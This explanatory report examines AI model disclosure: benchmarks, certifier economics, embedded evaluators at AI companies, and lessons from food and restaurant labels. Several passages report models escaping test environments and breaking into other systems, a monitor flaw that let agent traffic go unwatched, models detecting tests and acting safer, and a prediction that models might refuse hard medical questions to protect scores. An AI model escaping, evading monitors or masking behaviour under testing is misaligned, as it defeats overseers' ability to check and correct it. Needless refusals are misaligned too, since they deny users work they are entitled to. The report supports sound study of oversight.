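Of the things a developer reports, the benchmark score is most like the sodium figure on a food label. But if a model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, two runs will differ by 4 points or more about one time in six. A tester who gets 76% where the developer published 80% has therefore not necessarily caught the developer lying. To repeat the test, the tester also needs the settings, which developers usually omit.

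Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers want to protect their systems and evaluators want to protect their unpublished test questions. A developer that saw the questions could train its model on them.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers send each model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, and that the auditor publish the scores at launch. It acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the auditor's copy matches the public one. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing body, had this problem with ordinary goods. It used to order test samples from manufacturers, but found that the samples had been manipulated and now buys them in shops, according to *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017). An AI tester can similarly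 test the public model through an ordinary customer account, but only after release.

Outsiders can sometimes disprove a statement about training data, for example by getting the model to reproduce a novel that the developer says it never used. But they can't confirm that a list of sources is complete without seeing the developer's records.

Dangerous capabilities are also easier to prove than to rule out, since a successful test is enough to prove one, while a failed test may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside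 them could have discovered or verified it.

### What a certifier gains by revealing

When buyers can't check a claim themselves, a certifier could do it for them. A certifier is a third party that examines a product and makes a statement about its quality. In 1999, Alessandro Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors would choose to reveal almost nothing if it set its own fee and its own reporting rule.

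Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay the average for products they can't tell apart. The certifier could do either of two things:

- It could publish each seller's exact quality for a fee *f*. The fee works like the disclosure cost in the earlier model, so only sellers above 2*f* pay it. The certifier earns *f*(1 − 2*f*) per seller in the market, which is at most 1/8, when *f* is 1/4.
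- It could issue a certificate that reveals only that the seller has one. If buyers treat any seller without a certificate as the worst, at 0, every seller wants one. Certified products then sell for the overall average of 1/2, so the certifier can charge almost 1/2 and sell to everyone.

The empty certificate earns about four times as much. Sellers buy it to avoid suspicion, and buyers learn nothing they didn't know before.

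Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Stahl and Strausz add that the monopoly result depends on the certifier charging the same fee whatever it finds, since a certifier that can vary its fee does best by revealing everything. They also note that certification in Lizzeri's model only moves money between sellers, whereas in a lemons market it can bring good products back on sale. Even so, the empty certificate resembles a line in a system card that names an outside tester but gives none of its findings.

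#### Who should pay

Stahl and Strausz conclude that honest commercial certifiers serve buyers better when sellers pay them. If sellers can buy a certificate, buyers can learn about a product from the lack of one, because a seller with a good product would have bought it. Buyers can't infer anything about the product from a missing test if only they can order tests.

A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty. If a model costs $6 and is equally likely to be worth $10 or $2 to a customer, buying it untested breaks even on average. A customer who tests it first and buys only if it is good gains $4 half the time, so the test is worth $2. If the customer is already 90% sure that the model is good, the test is worth only 40 cents, because it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $4 loss. The certifier therefore does best by setting the price of its test so that buyers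 remain as unsure as possible.

Stahl and Strausz acknowledge that buyer certification may be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost. They also leave bribery and capture out of their model, which matters because the best-known failure of seller-paid certification occurred in credit ratings.

Companies that issued complex securities could ask several rating agencies for an opinion and pay to publish the most favourable, a practice economists call rating shopping. This can inflate the published rating even if every agency is honest. If three testers each measure a model with a random error of 2 points, the highest of their three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that companies gain more from shopping when products are complicated, because raters disagree more about them. Raters are likely to disagree about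 large AI models too, since these are among the most complicated products.

### A regulated test and an unchecked label

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass an official test with a precise instrument, a numerical limit and heavy penalties for cheating. In the American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on public roads, and they reported the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed laboratory tests. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

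The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where emissions reached up to 40 times the limit. The agency counted about 482,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted to about 11 million worldwide. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

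The regulators made the mistake of using a test that a car's software could detect. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same gas with similar accuracy under conditions that the software did not identify as a test.

Apple's privacy labels failed for a different reason, which is that developers fill them in themselves. Since December 2020 Apple has required app developers to declare what data their apps collect, in a format soon compared to nutrition labels. In a 2022 paper, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared the labels of 1,759 apps from the British App Store with how the apps behaved. About 22% of the apps were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one piece of tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company's server the first time someone opened the app.

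An app that contacts such a server doesn't necessarily have a false label, since Apple's definition of collecting data has exceptions. Some developers may also have mislabeled their apps by mistake, because they build them from other companies' code and may not know what that code sends. Vendors that build on GPT-4 have the same difficulty when a city asks about training data. But the study shows that outsiders could check these labels with fairly few resources. Apple could have checked them the same way before publishing them.

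### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing of AI has consisted of sending prompts to a model over the internet, and even that was once rare. METR, under an earlier name, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

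In 2026 evaluators began to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. They found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this flaw.

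The second case followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

#### What the companies promised

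In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

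The arrangements that followed vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and company | Size | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Comparable to an employee's | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
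| Transluce at OpenAI, starting in December | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work, but welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

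In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that by 4 December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

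#### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Developers choose their evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they check is a smaller problem than it is in credit ratings. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them.

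An evaluator still depends on the developer for access, which can influence its work much as a fee would. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

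Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged the social ties, but it has also published unwelcome conclusions, which suggests that Gyges goes too far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. But Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to allow another review.

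#### Who controls publication

When the arrangement began, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove evidence. METR's first major report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with the disclosure that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

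Readers of that report rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR had less reason to slant the conclusion and could tell readers which important evidence was missing. But an outside expert who doubts the conclusion can't retrace the reasoning the way a second laboratory can retest a lasagna.

An extra restriction in OpenAI's terms bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

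The four-company assessment made rating shopping possible. METR gave companies private reports before they approved the use of their private information, and they could withdraw silently at any point until that approval. A company that disliked its report could have left without anyone outside knowing it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named ones participated.

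More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It calls for evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as highly privileged employees, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for redactions to be temporary and limited to purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's blanket ban on publishing results about internal models appears to go beyond those limits, although the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

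A developer can also influence the result by choosing when it is evaluated. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company with this choice may invite evaluators when it expects good news. They recommend a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every three months. American regulators already station inspectors permanently in nuclear plants and the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, though, whereas an AI company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

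More access also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, a distinction Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

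Unlike the sodium content of a lasagna, a language model's behaviour may change if the model detects a test. Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the real tasks where it has the opportunity, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct the underestimate.

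Developers now discuss this problem in their own safety documents, as Google did in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March with access to an unredacted version. METR found the risk low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

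A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. For its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked whether recognition affected behaviour by suppressing patterns inside the model that were associated with the idea of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so those tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

Like the test results of Volkswagen's cars, a model's results can be accurate and still give a false picture of ordinary use, because the product responds to signs of a test. A model may detect a test from an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat, as the cars did from a motionless steering wheel.

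The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, and the company knew that its cars broke the law. A model could acquire evaluation awareness without anyone designing it, from training text that describes AI tests or from training exercises that resemble them. The developer may then be as misled as its customers, in which case the first premise of the unravelling argument, that the seller knows the quality of its own product, would not hold.

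This also limits what penalties can do. The threat of a fine can deter a carmaker from installing cheating software, but it can't make an AI developer disclose something the developer hasn't discovered, and it could even discourage the developer from looking. Investigators could find Volkswagen's instructions in the car's software, whereas a model's tendency to behave well under observation is spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

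For cars, the remedy was to measure emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in real work, and the need to do this is one of the better arguments for putting evaluators inside companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest sampling records of the developer's own AI agents, and testing versions saved during training in case a worrying tendency appears and then suddenly vanishes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

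Every car journey produces exhaust, so a short drive was enough to reveal the Jetta's excess emissions. But records of a model's real work may rarely include a realistic chance for it to do serious harm, and evaluators who wait for one may learn that the model is dangerous only after the harm has occurred.

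## What compulsory labels have changed in other markets

A compulsory label can change a market in three ways. Buyers may read it and choose something else, or sellers may change the product so that the label looks better. Regulators, journalists and websites may also use the published figures to pressure sellers, even if no customer reads them.

When governments required labels for food, restaurants and health care, customers were often not the only ones to respond. Sellers did too, in ways that sometimes helped customers and sometimes harmed them. Sellers' responses matter for AI because few customers read system cards, and a law that made model cards compulsory would achieve little if it influenced only the people who read them.

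### Buyers who choose differently

In 2008 New York City began requiring chain restaurants to print calories on their menus. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) compared every purchase at 222 Starbucks cafés in New York with those at 94 in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule. The data covered more than 100 million transactions over 14 months.

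The average purchase fell 6%, from 247 calories to 232, and stayed lower for the ten months the data covered. Customers hardly changed their drinks but cut food calories by 14%, mostly by buying fewer items. Customers who had averaged more than 250 calories per purchase cut their calories by 26%. Starbucks' revenue didn't change on average.

Starbucks had already offered the same calorie figures in brochures and online. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of other fast-food restaurants in which only 0.1% of customers paid attention to calorie information on posters or in brochures. Moving a number to the place where people make their choice can therefore matter more than first publishing it elsewhere. The reduction was only 15 calories per purchase at one chain, and nobody knows whether customers ate more at home to compensate.

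Chile went further in June 2016 by requiring a warning on the front of any packaged food that exceeded a limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) used Walmart's sales records for 524,000 regular shoppers to study breakfast cereals. Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to those without one.

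The effect depended on what people had believed about a cereal before it was labelled. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to estimate the calories in each cereal. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones, and the loss lasted. Cereals that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within six months.

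Labels seem to do more in trials than in shops. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* combined 134 studies and found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6. If half of shoppers would have made the healthier choice without a warning, the warnings would raise that share to 78%. No supermarket study described here found a shift that large, perhaps because real shoppers have habits, are in a hurry and spend their own money.

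Habit is an even bigger obstacle when switching takes effort. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American federal retirees by Ginger Jin and Alan Sorensen, in which published quality ratings led only 0.7% of retirees to change their health plan. The ratings were worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over all retirees. A company that has built its software around one AI model may be similarly slow to switch to another.

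### Sellers who change the product

Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of food labelling in 2019. They measured both what people consumed and what manufacturers put in the food:

| Measure | Average change with labelling |
|---|---|
| Energy that people consumed | −6.6% |
| Total fat that people consumed | −10.6% |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% |

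The largest change came from manufacturers, who could replace the oils that contained trans fat without changing the taste of most foods much. Changing the recipe, which economists call reformulation, also helps shoppers who never read a label. The trans fat figure comes from only a few studies, though, and labels weren't the only pressure on manufacturers. New York City, for example, restricted trans fat in restaurants soon after the United States added it to the Nutrition Facts panel in 2006.

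Chile's cereal makers also changed their recipes, often by just enough to avoid a warning:

| Limit per 100 grams | Cereals above the limit in 2016 | Of these, below it by 2018 | Of these, just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 calories | 55 | 13 | 8 |
| 22.5 grams of sugar | 27 | 9 | 6 |

A warning label gives manufacturers a reason to change a product just enough to meet the limit. A cereal with 360 calories can lose its warning with a cut of about 3%, whereas one with 500 would need a cut of 30%. Further cuts to a cereal that already has 340 wouldn't change its label. Economists call the resulting cluster of products near the limit "bunching".

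A label can succeed despite bunching. The average sugar content of Chilean cereals, weighted by their earlier sales, fell by 11.5%. Using a model of the market, Barahona and colleagues estimated that the labels would have benefited consumers by 1.1% of their spending on cereal if manufacturers had done nothing. They estimated that the manufacturers' responses made this benefit about 70% larger, assuming that the new recipes tasted the same as the old ones.

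In the model, a regulator who cares only about informing shoppers would choose the limit that best separates healthy cereals from unhealthy ones. A stricter limit gives manufacturers more reason to change their recipes, and in the simulations it raised the benefit to consumers by a further 20%.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the analysis to all food sold at Walmart in Chile. After the law took effect, shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories for each dollar they spent. They switched between products of the same kind, such as from one cereal to another, but hardly at all from cereal to eggs or fruit.

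Whether manufacturers reformulated a product depended on how much it cost to change. They changed nearly all the yogurts that exceeded the sugar limit, but fewer than 10% of the cookies. They could use another sweetener in yogurt, but sugar gives a cookie its bulk, and the cookie may crumble without it. When Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, manufacturers reformulated many of the easily changed products again, bringing them to just below the new limits.

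The law applied to the whole country at once, so no part of Chile was left without labels as a comparison. It also banned schools from selling products with warnings and companies from advertising them to young children, and those bans may have caused some of the fall in sugar. But the clusters just below the limits are hard to explain without the labels.

### Los Angeles restaurant grades

For years, the best-known evidence that disclosure improves safety came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months the county had begun giving every inspected restaurant a grade card for its window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county immediately required restaurants to display the card, while others took months to do so.

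Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants and reported three results:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%, where display was compulsory. This allows for separate changes in the scoring rules.
- Customers responded to the grades. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before, but under compulsory display it rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C.
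- Hospital admissions for illnesses carried by food fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

The third result, the fall in illness, mattered most because it seemed to rule out the possibility that scores had risen without kitchens getting cleaner. That could have happened if inspectors had become more generous once a low score could cost a restaurant money.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reached a different conclusion after extending the hospital data from five years to 26 and adding laboratory reports of illness. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks, mainly because of contaminated eggs, and it was fading when the grades arrived. Orange County, next door to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella cases fell just as steeply:

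| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, the first year of grades in Los Angeles | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies the original method to places where the policy didn't change. The method estimated that hospital admissions fell by about 27% with compulsory grades in Los Angeles, and by about 24% in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the estimated effect of the grades disappeared.

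In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell relative to central and northern California but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. One possible explanation is that the grades also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find it implausible that grading in one county immediately cut illness by 20% across the whole region. They add that including just two earlier years of data removes the effect, even relative to the rest of the state.

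Ho and colleagues make the stronger case, because the outbreak explains why illness also fell in counties that didn't grade restaurants. They didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so it remains likely that customers responded to the grades. But without the health result, it is much harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. By 2019 nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades. Someone had cited the 20% figure in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues found.

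### Officials and websites that use the data

Some sellers improve after disclosure even though their customers can't switch to a competitor. Massachusetts households can't choose their water supplier, but since the late 1990s larger water companies have had to mail customers a report on contaminants. Dranove and Jin report that these companies cut their violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. Lost sales can't explain the drop, so complaints, embarrassment or pressure from officials probably do.

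Disclosure can have less effect than penalties. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond compared 42 American states between 1993 and 2002 and found that pupils' test scores rose where schools faced consequences for poor results. Publishing a report card for each school without such consequences had no effect.

Websites can bring a disclosure to people who would otherwise miss it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial in which the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. When Yelp added an alert about serious violations, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another. The city had already collected the scores, so the improvement came from showing them where people choose restaurants.

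Published data also lets outsiders check the system behind the label. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection records let intermediaries examine how well food safety programmes work. Ho also found that New York's restaurant grades were unreliable because inspectors differed so much from one another.

### Effort moves to what the label measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that rewarding only some of a person's tasks can backfire because the person spends more time on those tasks and less on the others. This multitask argument applies equally to a seller whose label lists some qualities and omits others.

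Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of staff time to divide between two attributes of a model. The quality of each attribute is the square root of the weeks spent on it, so each extra week helps less than the one before. At first, customers reward both attributes equally. Then a law puts one of them on a compulsory card, which doubles the reward for improving it. The developer now maximises its total reward by dividing its time in proportion to the squares of the two rewards, or four to one.

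| Attribute | Weeks before | Quality before | Weeks after | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on the card | 50 | 7.1 | 80 | 8.9 |
| Not listed | 50 | 7.1 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 14.1 | 100 | 13.4 |

The listed attribute improves by 26%, and the unlisted one gets 37% worse. A customer who cares equally about both is slightly worse off, although every figure on the card is true and better than before. The developer could avoid this loss by hiring more staff, but it would need 250 weeks of staff time in total to keep 50 for the unlisted attribute.

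American nursing homes seem to have behaved much like this. The federal government collects many measures of their quality but publishes only some. According to Dranove and Jin, Susan Feng Lu found that after publication began, the unpublished measures got worse. The published ones improved, but by too little to rule out chance, and the homes didn't devote more resources to quality. More encouragingly, another study of the same programme found that the worse homes improved relative to the better ones, especially where competition was strong.

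The multitask argument mostly did not hold in Chile. Barahona and colleagues checked whether manufacturers that cut one nutrient to avoid a warning had increased others that were still below their limits. They found little sign of this, and reformulation typically improved several nutrients at once. A recipe with less sugar may also have fewer calories, whereas a nurse who spends an hour on one task can't spend it on another. Whether a label harms unlisted qualities therefore depends on whether they compete with the listed ones for the same resources.

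### Improving the score by turning patients away

A seller can also improve its figures by choosing its customers. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the formula missed, and could improve their figures by turning those patients away.

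Suppose the formula gives a patient a 4% risk of dying in surgery, and the surgeon can tell the real risk is 10%. Without surgery the risk of dying is 20%, so operating is the right decision. But it would probably make the surgeon's published record look worse, and the record doesn't count patients who die after a surgeon turns them away.

In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, hospitals and surgeons selected healthier patients for surgery. Spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. Another study found that surgery for minority patients in New York declined relative to surgery for white patients.

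Some American schools responded to published test results in similar ways. Researchers found that schools placed weak pupils in special education, where their scores didn't count, although national trends may explain part of this. In Chicago, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used suspicious answer patterns to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating increased after the city began holding schools accountable for low scores.

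Buyers sometimes correct for misleading figures. A fertility clinic with young patients will have a high birth rate even if its treatment is ordinary, but Dranove and Jin cite evidence that such clinics lost market share once birth rates were published, which suggests that patients allowed for age. Those patients had strong reasons to study the figures, and age is an easy factor to understand. Few readers of a model card could make a similar correction for an unusually easy set of test questions.

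### The conditions for success

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied many disclosure systems for their 2007 book, *Full Disclosure*. They argued that disclosure works when information becomes part of the routine by which people make a decision, and their response becomes part of the seller's routine in turn. That requires several things to go right, and a restaurant grade is better placed than a model card on most of them:

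| Condition | Restaurant grade | Model card or system card |
|---|---|---|
| The information matters to a choice the user is making | Where to eat tonight | Which model to use, though some of the risks fall on other people |
| It arrives when and where the user decides | In the window | Usually on a separate web page or in a PDF |
| The user can understand it | One letter | Often tens of thousands of words |
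| The seller notices that users have responded | Takings fall after a bad grade | Customers rarely say which omission or result put them off |
| The seller gains more by improving than by ignoring users or gaming the measure | Usually, if inspectors are strict | Depends on the test and who runs it |

Ho and colleagues point out that the book used restaurant grading as its model case and relied entirely on evidence from Los Angeles. The revenue figures still support the book's argument about users, since diners did respond to a simple grade in the right place. Its argument about sellers is weaker, because a seller may improve its score without improving its product.

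Large businesses come closer to meeting these conditions than ordinary users do, partly because they can tell a developer why it lost their business. A compulsory model card would therefore probably influence developers through a small number of demanding customers, and through regulators and journalists.

### Predictions for a compulsory model card

Evidence from other markets suggests six predictions about what would happen if a law required every developer to publish a short card with a fixed list of test results, measured under standard conditions.

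1. **Cheap improvements would come first.** Developers would quickly fix listed problems that need only a filter or some extra training, as Chilean manufacturers did with yogurt. Problems built into the way a model works would change as little as the cookies did. The prediction would be wrong if expensive and cheap problems improved at the same rate.

2. **Customers would react mainly to surprises.** A poor result would cost a developer more if people had thought its model was good in that respect. If everyone already knows that chatbots invent facts, a line that confirms it would change few decisions. Results that hardly differ between models would also do little, much like warnings in food categories where every product has one.

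3. **Results would cluster just inside any limit.** If the card had to display a warning when a model gave harmful answers to more than 2% of test questions, many models would score 1.8% or 1.9%. Some would really be safer than before. Others would be the luckiest of several runs, unless the law required developers to report them all. A cluster of developers' own results that vanished when outsiders repeated the tests would be a sign of gaming.

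4. **Developers would narrow what they count.** A developer could remove a language with a high error rate from the card's list of intended uses, so that its results no longer counted. It might also make the model refuse difficult medical questions to avoid recording wrong answers. Like the sickest heart patients, the people with the hardest requests could end up with worse service while the published figures improved. A rule that counted refusals and fixed the list of languages would make this harder.

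5. **Unlisted attributes would get worse where they compete for the same staff or computing power.** If the card listed tests for biological weapons but not for manipulation of users, safety teams would have a reason to move from the second to the first. Where the same work improves both, the unlisted attribute should improve too. More careful training data, for instance, might reduce several kinds of error at once.

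6. **Most people who benefited would never read the card.** They would benefit because developers had changed their models, or because a regulator, large customer or website had acted on the results. A count of page views would therefore underestimate what the law had achieved. If models stayed the same and only a few customers switched, this prediction would be wrong.

Testing the fifth prediction would take planning. Lu could see that nursing homes had got worse on unpublished measures only because the government was collecting those measures anyway. An AI regulator could run tests that don't appear on the card, without telling developers in advance which ones. This would show whether unlisted qualities were declining and give developers less reason to neglect them.

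Showing that the card had reduced harm would be harder. Legislators often act after a scandal or a run of accidents, when the number of incidents is unusually high and may soon fall anyway. Los Angeles shows how easily a new disclosure rule can get the credit for such a fall. Researchers would need several years of incident records from before the law, and records for similar models that it didn't cover.

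## Disclosure laws for AI models, and where the label comparison fails

Since August 2025, European Union law has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to document them. Two California disclosure laws took effect in January 2026, and a New York law follows in January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to report a fixed list of results in fixed units, like a nutrition panel. The public mostly gets summaries that developers write in their own words, while regulators and business customers get more detail.

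| Law | Who must disclose | What the public gets | What others get | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Regulators: technical documentation on request, and risk and incident reports on the most powerful models. Business customers: facts they need to build on the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
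| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Regulators: incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training datasets | Nothing | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | Regulators: incident reports within 72 hours, and periodic risk reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

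### What the EU requires, and who sees it

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model has four duties:

1. write technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request
2. give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
3. adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
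4. publish a summary of the content used for training

Only the fourth duty requires a public document. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and architecture, are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. Developers of these models must also notify the Commission, reduce risks and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must test the models using "standardised protocols and tools", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's text, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

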